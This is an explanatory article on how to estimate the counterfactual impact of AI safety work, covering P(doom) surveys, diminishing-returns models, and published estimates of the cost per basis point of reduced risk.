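# Estimating the Counterfactual Impact of AI Safety Work

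## What does it mean to measure the impact of AI safety work?

People do AI safety work to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, by which most of them mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, to monitor those systems, and to understand how they work inside. Policy staff draft laws, advise officials and run campaigns. Field-builders recruit and train newcomers through courses and fellowships. Donors fund much of this work. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February 2026 questionnaire, offered respondents fourteen sub-fields to choose from, including corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States.

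The field is small. Hazem Hassan's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers, a little over half of them technical, at 113 organisations. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), who studies how philanthropists should set priorities, expects donors to give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, roughly $1.2 billion of it from Coefficient Giving, the largest such funder. That excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

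A donor with $1 million or a student choosing a career would like to know how much their money or work would lower the chance of catastrophe. Nobody can observe that reduction, even afterwards. Suppose a research programme cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. Most likely, no catastrophe would happen with or without the programme, and the following years would look the same whether it worked, failed, or guarded against a danger that never existed. If a catastrophe does happen, the programme may still have lowered the risk.

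A charity that hands out malaria nets can compare villages that got nets with villages that did not. Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out that a similar trial of AI safety work would need several copies of the world, each with a different safety strategy. Evaluators can instead observe intermediate results, such as papers, new laws, and the later careers of fellows. Some of these allow proper comparisons. For instance, a fellowship could follow the applicants just above and just below its bar for admission and see which group did better. But getting from "more fellows became researchers" to "the risk fell by this much" requires a personal judgement about what researchers achieve. Sempere warns that if you push this far enough, "you yourself might not trust the estimates you have produced."

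### Counterfactual, marginal and average impact

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. For AI safety it is a difference between two probabilities:

impact = P(catastrophe without the work) − P(catastrophe with the work)

Suppose a team publishes a method for catching AI systems that deceive their operators, and it lowers the risk from 10.00% to 9.98%. If nobody else would have found the method in time, the team's impact is 0.02 percentage points. If a second team would otherwise have found a weaker version that lowered the risk to 9.99%, the first team's impact is 0.01 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to jobs, because an employer who doesn't hire one applicant will usually hire another.

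The result of this subtraction can be negative. In the comments on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that the hard part is having a positive impact at all. Michael Dickens added that much past safety research probably did harm, because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another commenter cited a model by the research group Rethink Priorities. Under its default settings, a small safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. This means it has roughly a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

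Marginal impact is the effect of one more unit of effort, and average impact is the total effect divided by all the units. If 1,000 researchers have together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each has contributed a thousandth of a point on average. The 1,001st researcher may contribute only a fifth as much, since the first thousand have already taken the most promising problems. A common modeling assumption is that each doubling of total effort brings the same gain, so marginal impact declines as effort grows.

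People often use average impact to make decisions that depend on marginal impact. Stein-Perlman, in a forum comment on the monetary value of a strong researcher's work, warns against the loose phrase "marginal person". An established researcher's marginal value is probably a little below their proportional share of the field's total impact. Persuading a new person to join is worth much less, because newcomers tend to contribute far less than the average member. Stein-Perlman also estimates that one year of the whole nonprofit field is worth about 50 billion times as much as a marginal dollar. Donors spend about $1.6 billion on such a year, so the average dollar would be about thirty times as productive as the last one. Part of that gap may reflect the talent of the people in the field rather than anything special about the early dollars. Even so, a donor who judged a new gift by the average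 would greatly overestimate its impact.

### Absolute and relative reductions

A claim that a project "cuts the risk by 5%" could mean a relative or an absolute reduction. If the risk is 20%, a 5% relative reduction lowers it to 19%, while an absolute reduction of five percentage points lowers it to 15%, a drop five times as large. The gap widens as the starting risk shrinks. At a risk of 1%, a 5% relative reduction removes 0.05 percentage points, while an absolute reduction of five points is impossible.

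This confusion arose in the discussion of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, where one participant complained that "5%" was badly defined. The participant thought that, on the most intuitive reading, about thirty good explainer videos would improve the US government's competence on AI risk by more than 5%, because that competence was close to zero and a 5% increase would be tiny. The survey's question on AI policy had specified a much larger change, a shift in the whole range of likely US policies from one centred on the 50th-percentile outcome to one centred on the 55th. The participant granted that this was better defined.

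### The chain that most estimates multiply

Since no one can measure the final effect directly, most estimates break it into factors and multiply them:

reduction in risk = P × r × s × c

Here P is the probability of catastrophe, r is the fraction of P that a given body of safety work could remove, s is one contributor's share of that work, and c is the fraction of that contribution that would not have happened otherwise.

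Hazem's post supplies a set of inputs for a student who graduates in 2029 and becomes a safety researcher. Hazem assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5% of the risk, in relative terms, and puts the research done so far at about 15,000 researcher-years, adjusted for quality. The student gets 3.6 working years before the expected arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most jobs as well as people can. Juniors produce less than the average researcher, so Hazem counts the first two years at 0.3 of a normal year and the rest at 0.7, which comes to about 1.7 adjusted years. Finally, Hazem guesses that 30% of this output would not have happened without the student. With a 25% probability of catastrophe, and with the gain from the next doubling spread evenly over the years that make it up, the sum runs as follows:

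- 25% × 5% = 1.25 percentage points, the reduction from the next 15,000 researcher-years
- 1.25 points × (1.7 ÷ 15,000) = 0.00014 points, the student's part of that
- 0.00014 points × 30% = 0.00004 points, the part that is counterfactual

These inputs are not equally well supported. The discount for juniors comes from data on Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produce about 15% of the output. The 5% comes from a range suggested by a commenter on an online forum, and Hazem says nobody has measured it. Hazem calls the 30% "a judgment call". The estimate is the product of four factors, so it is no more reliable than the weakest of them, and at least two are close to guesses.

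Sempere starts at the other end of the chain, with the whole field. He guesses what it has achieved and divides the total, because the chance that one researcher's project averts a catastrophe is too small for most people to have any feel for. Some years before publishing the figure, he guessed that the AI safety community had lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. The field's total effect is easier to imagine than one project's, but the top of his range is still 200 times the bottom.

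The first factor in the chain, the probability of catastrophe, is easy to misuse because forecasters normally allow for the safety work they expect other people to do. If a forecaster says 10% and existing work has already removed two percentage points, the risk without the field would be 12%. An estimate of the whole field's impact therefore has to start from 12%, and an estimate of a newcomer's impact from 10%.

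### Basis points and microdooms

Results like 0.00004 percentage points are hard to read, so two small units have come into use. A basis point, a term from finance, is 0.01 percentage points of probability. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. The student in the example averts about 0.4 microdooms.

Stein-Perlman guesses that extra money for AI safety nonprofits currently reduces the risk of AI takeover by about 15 basis points per $1 billion. That is 1,500 microdooms per $1 billion, or 1.5 microdooms per $1 million. At that rate, reducing the risk by one basis point costs about $67 million.

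Inverting a figure this way is safe for a single number but not for an average over uncertain ones, as Sempere notes. Suppose averting a basis point of risk is equally likely to cost $10 million or $1 billion. The average cost is $505 million. But $1 million averts either 0.1 or 0.001 basis points, about 0.05 on average, which corresponds to about $20 million per basis point. The risk averted per dollar is the right quantity for a donor who wants to avert the most expected risk with a fixed budget.

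### How far apart estimates of P(doom) are

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The most recent large set of figures comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and others in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the chance, by 2100, of an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

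In the February 2026 survey of safety leaders, 59 people who had attended a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. AI researchers at large give lower estimates. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) cites a median of about 5% for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, tend to give even lower estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the risk. The worried experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

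The table runs each estimate through the chain above, with every other input left as it was.

| Who | Outcome | Probability | Microdooms averted by the student | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.002 | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
| Superforecasters in a large tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.006 | Hazem |
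| Median expert, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 0.03 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers | Extremely bad outcomes such as extinction | about 5% | 0.09 | AlexChalk |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 0.17 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Worried experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.34 | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
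| AI safety leaders | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 0.43 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* |

Some of the spread in P(doom) estimates comes from the wording. In the comments on the safety leaders' survey, the researcher Buck Shlegeris put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and largely agreed with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt in which a takeover leads to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. His P(doom) would thus be about 35% or about 9%, depending on whether "doom" means takeover or extinction.

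Selection explains some more of this, because people who think the danger is slight seldom become AI safety leaders. One commenter objected that the summit's guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking even within AI safety. Yet those guests' estimates still ranged from 5% to 95%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists individual estimates as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess."

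P multiplies everything after it, so an error in P changes the result by the same factor. Hazem's post, for example, originally used a probability of 0.75%, which it credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then wrote in to say that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. In the worked example, that correction alone raises the student's impact from 0.013 to 0.43 microdooms, a factor of 33.

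Whether an estimate in absolute terms is believable still depends on the reader's P, even though P does not appear in it. Stein-Perlman's figure of 15 basis points per $1 billion means that $1 billion would remove 0.6% of the risk for a reader who puts it at 25%, but about two-fifths of the risk for one who shares the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

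## How does the risk fall as safety effort grows?

The factor r in the chain above, the fraction of the risk that a body of safety work could remove, depends on how much work people have already done. Nobody has data that link effort to risk, so modellers assume a curve. The most common choice is logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of total effort brings the same gain. The argument for this choice is based mainly on our ignorance of how hard the problem is, and only slightly on the record of safety research.

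### One problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't guess even to within a factor of ten. In this model, effort achieves nothing until the total reaches a threshold, D, which solves the whole problem. Since nobody knows D beforehand, the chance of success at total effort x is the probability that D is at most x.

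His test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulties should hold more than about 30% of the probability. He approximates such beliefs with a log-uniform distribution between a, the lowest plausible difficulty, and b, the highest. D is then as likely to lie between 100 and 200 as between 1,000 and 2,000. The probability density at D is 1 ÷ (D × ln(b/a)), where ln is the natural logarithm, and adding it up from a to x gives

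chance of success by effort x = ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

The slope of that curve is the gain from one more unit of effort:

marginal gain at effort x = 1 ÷ (x × ln(b/a))

Doubling the total effort adds ln 2 ÷ ln(b/a) whatever the starting point, while the gain from a single extra unit is inversely proportional to the total so far.

Suppose solving a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. That range contains about 13 doublings, and each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. After 1,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is 50%, and one more researcher-year adds 0.011 percentage points. After 10,000, one more adds a tenth as much.

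These are the odds before anyone starts. If researchers have put in 1,000 years and know they have failed, D must be above 1,000, and the chance that the next year succeeds doubles to 0.022%. The chance doubles only because b stays at 100,000. In practice, a long run of failure may also persuade people that the problem is harder than they thought, or impossible.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that real beliefs would form a hump, so the flat distribution is never exactly right. In his illustration, it is rarely off by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He also considers a Pareto distribution, which follows from knowing nothing about the scale of the problem. After x units of failed effort, the next unit succeeds with probability α/x, where the constant α reflects how likely the problem is to be extremely difficult. Marginal gains fall as 1/x under both assumptions.

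### From one problem to a whole field

AI safety is probably several problems of differing difficulty, such as catching deceptive models, protecting models from theft and passing a law. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to fields like this by assuming that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. About as many problems then need 1,000 to 10,000 units of effort as need 100 to 1,000. Solving the harder group takes ten times as much effort for the same benefit, so total benefit rises by a fixed amount each time effort grows tenfold.

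This claim is stronger than the first. For a single problem, the smooth curve describes only what people should expect, while the actual history is one sudden jump from failure to success. In a field of many problems, the actual history should also follow the curve.

The order in which researchers take up the problems matters little. Returns are roughly logarithmic whether they start with the problems that offer the most value for effort or with the easiest ones. If they work on everything at once, returns decline more slowly. Cotton-Barratt tested this on a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have cut it by a factor of 2. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspects that the difference is an artefact, because the spreadsheet runs out of problems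 while researchers in real fields keep finding new ones.

There is less real-world evidence. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post, cites mathematics, where a roughly constant percentage of conjectures is proved each year while the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. Each doubling of total effort therefore settles about the same percentage. If that is a percentage of the conjectures still open, rather than of all conjectures, the pattern fits the Pareto version best, though the two percentages are hard to tell apart while most conjectures remain open. The bigger weakness of this evidence is that mathematicians can count proofs, while AI safety researchers have no agreed list of problems and can't say how much risk each solution removed.

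### Where the logarithmic curve fails

The curve fails when people know that success takes some minimum amount of work. A commenter on the tractability post gave the example of a COVID vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing because neither sum could pay to distribute doses to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given a real chance of success. A known maximum also distorts the curve. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units of effort, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that level.

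Time is another limit, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones and new staff need training. The formula leaves this out and counts a hundred people working for one year the same as ten people working for ten. A field that doubles its headcount a few months before the deadline therefore makes less progress than the formula predicts.

Success may also require solving several problems, with no benefit from solving only some of them. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe takes two independent solutions, and each doubling of effort adds ten percentage points to the chance of finding each one. As the separate chances rise from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%, the chance of finding both rises from 1% to 4%, 9% and 16%. Each doubling adds more than the one before, and early effort looks nearly useless until later effort completes it. The field-wide argument also fails if one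 discovery matters far more than all the others, a case that Cotton-Barratt excludes. The field then behaves like the single problem again, with a sudden jump at a point nobody can predict.

### What the curve implies for one career

With "points of risk removed" in place of "chance of success", the same formula gives an estimate of one person's impact. Suppose the ideal AI safety workforce is 100,000 people, and growing from one person to that size would remove 20 percentage points of risk. For a field of 350, one more career averts

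0.20 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000) = 0.00005, or about 50 microdooms.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites a count of roughly 400 people working on alignment in 2022, a little above a workforce of 350. With the 1,100 full-time workers counted in September 2025, the estimated value of the next career drops by about two-thirds, to about 16 microdooms, because the field has roughly tripled.

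Raising the ideal size to a million people lowers the result by only a sixth. But the result is proportional to the 20-point reduction in risk, which is a guess. A reduction that large is impossible if the risk would be below 20% with no safety work at all. The calculation also attributes half of the reduction to the first 350 people. If the whole reduction is still to come, as the workforce grows from 1,100 to 100,000, the next career averts about 40 microdooms instead of 16.

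Doubling the field lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points in this calculation and by 1.25 in Hazem's. Yet Hazem's student averts only 1.4 microdooms, before any discount for work that others would have done anyway. Most of the difference in individual impact comes from how the two calculations measure total effort. This one counts people, so a newcomer adds one part in 1,100. Hazem counts all the research done so far, so the student's 1.7 adjusted years add one part in 8,800. Hazem's method is safer if the field expects AGI within a few years, because it should not then credit newcomers with full careers.

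The alternative to diminishing returns is a linear decline, in which each additional worker removes the same amount of risk. The table compares the curves.

| Assumption | Microdooms per extra career, 350 workers | 1,100 workers | 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: 20 points removed between 1 and 100,000 workers | 50 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Logarithmic: 10 points removed between 350 and 10,000 workers | 85 | 27 | 3 |
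| Linear: 10 points removed between 350 and 10,000 workers | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second and third rows show the same total effect from the expansion. Their estimates of one career's impact differ by a factor of nearly three at the field's current size, and which estimate is higher reverses once the field is large.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, assumes that the risk falls in a straight line over time. He guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He accepts that researchers solve the easy problems first, which slows progress. But he also expects the number of researchers to grow, and their work to become more relevant as the AI systems they study come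 to resemble the dangerous ones. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel.

McAleese's straight line is consistent with logarithmic returns if total effort doubles at regular intervals, because a constant gain per doubling is then also a constant gain per year. At 1.2 points per doubling, the risk falls by a point a year if total effort doubles about every 14 months. But it is hard to work out the value of one extra researcher from a yearly gain, because the researcher adds effort without adding time. McAleese also needed a much less accurate estimate than a donor choosing between AI safety and another cause would. He wanted to know whether delaying AI would reduce total risk, and natural dangers such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 points a year, so his estimate of one point a year could be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing the answer.

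### Can one problem be far harder to make progress on than another?

The tractability post tries to limit how wrong such guesses can be. It defines tractability as the share of a problem that people can expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it, and takes 10% as typical. The next doubling would solve all of a problem ten times as tractable, and few important problems are that easy. For a problem a tenth as tractable, each doubling would solve 1%, so even a thousandfold increase in resources, about ten doublings, would solve only a tenth of it. The post argues that most solvable problems are easier than that. As an example, it suggests that a thousand times the current resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. Most problems should therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, a 100-fold range.

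Hazem's 5% per doubling and the 6% implied by the headcount calculation (1.2 of 20 points) both fall in the lower half of this range. This is mildly reassuring at best, because with a 100-fold range, one doubling of the field could remove almost none of the risk or nearly all of it.

The argument also assumes logarithmic returns, and one commenter asked whether that assumes the conclusion. The post lists exceptions: problems that may be impossible, problems with a linear structure, and problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation. Alignment might belong in the last group. Another commenter noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, saw no promising approach to the core problem. Anyone who shares that view has little reason to accept the lower limit of 1%.

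### Why earlier work is worth more

In the basic logarithmic model, earlier safety work is more valuable because the arrival date of dangerous AI is uncertain. If everyone knew the date, only the total effort by then would matter, so there would be no reason to hurry.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early, after 5,000 researcher-years of safety work, or late, after 50,000. Work done today counts in both cases, so its value is proportional to ½ × 1/5,000 + ½ × 1/50,000, or 0.00011. Work done after the early date counts only if AI comes late, so its value is proportional to ½ × 1/50,000, or 0.00001. Today's work is worth eleven times as much, mainly because it makes up a larger share of the total if AI comes early.

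Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the same reasoning to choose between two kinds of research, one aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years and the other at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. He multiplied three ratios, using median guesses from colleagues at his institute:

- The early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, since people can see what it will need.
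- The late case would receive 10 times as much work in total, so a unit of work on the early case counted 10 times as much.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late case. The guesses about total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the lowest guess, the product falls to about 0.5, and extra work on the late case is more valuable.

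This first calculation leaves out the effect of today's research on later research. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the work on each case grows exponentially, so that a 1% boost now leaves the total permanently 1% higher. A unit of work is then worth more where people have done less so far, because it raises the total by a larger percentage. His colleagues' median guess was that the late case had already received three times as much work as the early one. This triples the value of a unit of work on the early case relative to the late case, from 0.22 to 0.66, so work on the late case is still worth about 1.5 times as much. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

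The first ratio is now the most out of date. His 20-year period ends in 2035, and in Hazem's calculation AGI arrives before then. If the early case is now at least as likely as the late one, and the other guesses stand, the early case comes out ahead in both models, by factors of 15 and 3.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Two papers from November 2026 by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examine timing in much more detail. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows one leading AI company through the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company divides its computing power among paying customers, capabilities research and safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard is the chance per month that it happens,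 given that it has not happened yet.

The hazard has two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however slowly the gain comes. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to learn something. What they learn goes into a stock of safety knowledge, S, which reduces both hazards:

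hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves every later hazard. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

In the main scenario, safety research gets 5% of the computing power and adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This rate was inferred, not measured, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example put the risk at 75% at full speed and about 40% under a regime where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual, and calculates the monthly rate that would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. A risk of 75% means H = 1.386. Twelve months of learning reduce H to 0.493, and the danger of waiting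 adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which is a risk of 40%.

So the 8.3% rate comes from two judgments and a modelling assumption. If the AI Futures Project had put the risk under the capped regime at 60%, the same method would have given about 3.6% a month. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, and the paper examines what a regulator can promise without knowing that amount.

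The curve also differs in shape from the logarithmic one, because the twentieth month of research removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard as the first. Diminishing returns apply only to the computing power used at one time. Doubling safety's share of that power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 100% speeds it up 2.7-fold. A year of research at the usual share removes 64% of later hazard, whereas Hazem guesses that doubling all the research ever done would remove 5% of the risk. Gan's company has far better AI to help with the research, which could explain part of the gap, and the rest comes from different guesses.

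Researchers can learn only so fast, so safety work takes a minimum amount of time. In the scenario, the final model without any safety knowledge would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so researchers must halve the hazard 5.8 times. Even with all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator can allow at most 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted rate, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the 30-month limit.

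Early research is also more valuable in this model, but for a different reason from Cotton-Barratt's. Early knowledge protects against everything that follows, and waiting adds little risk while the current model is weak. An extra month at the usual safety share lowers H by 0.117 at the beginning but raises it after about month 16. Gan tested two reasons to pause later: stronger models might make safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge might stop applying to later models. Neither alone changes the best time for a 12-month pause by more than about two months. Together they move it to month 9, where the pause cuts the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

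The second paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares taking the extra computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, and safety research gets most of the benefit early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. Starting from 25%, it falls to 14%. H drops by roughly half in both cases. Gan scaled the AI Futures Project's judgment about the pause to fit the lower starting risk, which kept safety research about as productive as before, so the 25% case tests the starting risk but not the doubtful rate. The 5% starting share may also be generous. Gan cites Anthropic figures showing that safety used about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026, and research is only part of its total computing.

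### How much should society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones of Stanford University weighs the cost of safety spending against the value of the lives it might save. He starts with a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. He assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He values each life at $10 million, as US agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

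Jones chose the effectiveness of spending without data, and the answer moves a long way with it:

| Removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% (baseline) | 15.8% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 0% |

The best amount to spend falls when spending is very effective, because less money is needed, and it is zero when spending is too ineffective. Jones tests for the second case by multiplying the effectiveness by the number of years and by what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove the removable risk. If the product is below 1, the best amount is zero. At baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

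Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing effectiveness, risk and the other main inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he put the minimum at about 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

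Jones's baseline is very pessimistic about how much risk spending removes. Spending the first 1% of GDP every year for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion and removes about 3.4 basis points of risk. That is roughly $900 billion per basis point, compared with Stein-Perlman's guess of $67 million. Part of the gap arises because the starting risk is only 1% here, and part because Jones's curve lacks the steep initial stretch of a logarithmic curve, which is where AI safety is now. Going from today's $1.6 billion a year to $310 billion takes about seven and a half doublings. If each doubling removed 5% of the remaining risk, sustained growth on that scale would remove about a third of the risk, compared with about 3% on Jones's curve.

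Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers by asking what a benevolent planner, choosing for all of humanity, would give up to avoid extinction. With a 3% discount rate and AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year, the planner would sacrifice 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That figure assumes fairly low risk aversion. With the higher risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%.

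They conclude that society underinvests in safety on a "colossal" scale. But the 87.5% is the most the planner would pay to remove the whole risk with certainty, and no research programme offers that. To set a budget, they would need a curve like Jones's that relates spending to risk. In Jones's baseline, people would pay 60% of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk, yet they should spend nothing if safety research is only a fifth as effective as he assumes.

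## What do published estimates say a dollar or a researcher buys?

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, calculates what society should be willing to pay for safety. Donors more often want to know what their money would buy, and published figures range from about $4 million to $20 billion per basis point. The range is this wide partly because people disagree about what safety work achieves, and partly because they quote a price per basis point for three different things.

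### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Sempere separates the three. In a world of 8 billion people, averting one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation. A price could then mean:

- The value of those lives. Sempere suggests $50,000 to $100,000 or more for a year of life. If each person has 40 years left, a basis point is worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion.
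- The break-even price, at which safety work saves lives as cheaply as the best global health charities. At about $5,000 per life, that is $4 billion.
- The cost, meaning the lowest price at which anyone can buy a basis point. This depends on what safety projects achieve, and the value of a life doesn't enter into it. Stein-Perlman's guess is $67 million.

A donor can use the break-even price to choose between malaria nets and AI safety, but choosing among safety projects requires knowing what the alternatives cost. Suppose a project would avert one basis point of risk for $1 billion. That is a quarter of the break-even price, so the project would be four times as good as malaria nets. But at Stein-Perlman's rate, the same $1 billion would avert 15 basis points elsewhere, so funding this project would waste more than nine-tenths of the money.

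Sempere suspects that this confusion has led people to overvalue projects meant to protect the long-term future. He compares it to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake.

The value also changes enormously with assumptions that have nothing to do with any project. In 2021 Sempere himself offered a price based on the value of a future with a constant population:

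price per basis point = 0.0001 × population × dollars per life ÷ discount rate

This calculation gives $70 billion with 7 billion people, $5,000 per life and a 5% discount rate. With 10 billion people and $10,000 per life, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.01% raises the price from $333 billion to $100 trillion. In *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, the charity evaluator SoGive calculated a figure as high as £2.5 × 10^55 by counting every being that might ever live. SoGive estimated that all the money in the world comes to no more than about £10^14.

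In an interview, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), mentioned a value of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. This widely cited figure is a break-even price, though readers can easily mistake it for a cost. Commenters on a forum thread explained that it came from a pandemic project that could absorb a lot of money. Open Philanthropy wanted a cautious minimum to compare with global health, and Cotra thought AI work was more cost-effective. The break-even price depends on counting future generations, because at $20 billion per basis point, saving one person alive today costs $25,000, about five times what a malaria charity needs.

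### Guesses about the price

That thread was *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%…* (2021). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and supplies much of the money for AI safety. Linch, who asked the question, also gave the most cited answer, which was that donors should fund work that reliably averts a basis point of existential risk for about $100 million, and pay up to about $300 million if the opportunity is urgent. At $1 billion, Linch leaned against funding a project now but favoured more research and some seed money.

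These figures are upper limits on what to pay, so the typical funded project should cost less. Linch derived them from a single project, unnamed in the thread, that people had recently come to see as worth funding. Linch then raised the price twice, once because other grantmakers probably expected less from the project and once because the movement might receive more money later. In 2022 Linch added a warning that the numbers were "off-the-cuff" and that too many people might build on them. According to Sempere, another forum member had already derived his own private estimates by working backwards from Linch's figure. Agreement between later figures and Linch's is therefore weak evidence for either.

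Simon Skade estimated the price of reducing risk by imagining that the movement lost some or all of its money, which was about $50 billion at the time. Skade put the risk over the next century at 10% with all the money, 10.13% with $2 billion less, and 17% with none. On these estimates, the last $2 billion averts 13 basis points of risk at about $154 million per basis point, and the whole $50 billion averts 700 at about $71 million per basis point. The marginal price is therefore a little over twice the average.

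Stein-Perlman first guessed $50 million per basis point for well-spent money, based on what felt comfortable to claim. Stein-Perlman then considered whether it would be acceptable to take $100 million from existing organisations in return for one basis point, thought that would do more harm than good, and cut the guess to $25 million for well-spent money and $50 million for typical spending. The 2026 figure of $67 million is only a third higher than the guess for typical spending, although it covers AI takeover alone and the field now has far more money.

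William Kiely estimated a cost of $34 million to $340 million using what Kiely called "a wrong method". Kiely started from someone else's expectation that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. If saving a life through global health costs $4,250, saving 800,000 lives that way would cost $3.4 billion, and the fund should be able to do it for a tenth to a hundredth of that. This method assumes the cost-effectiveness it is supposed to estimate.

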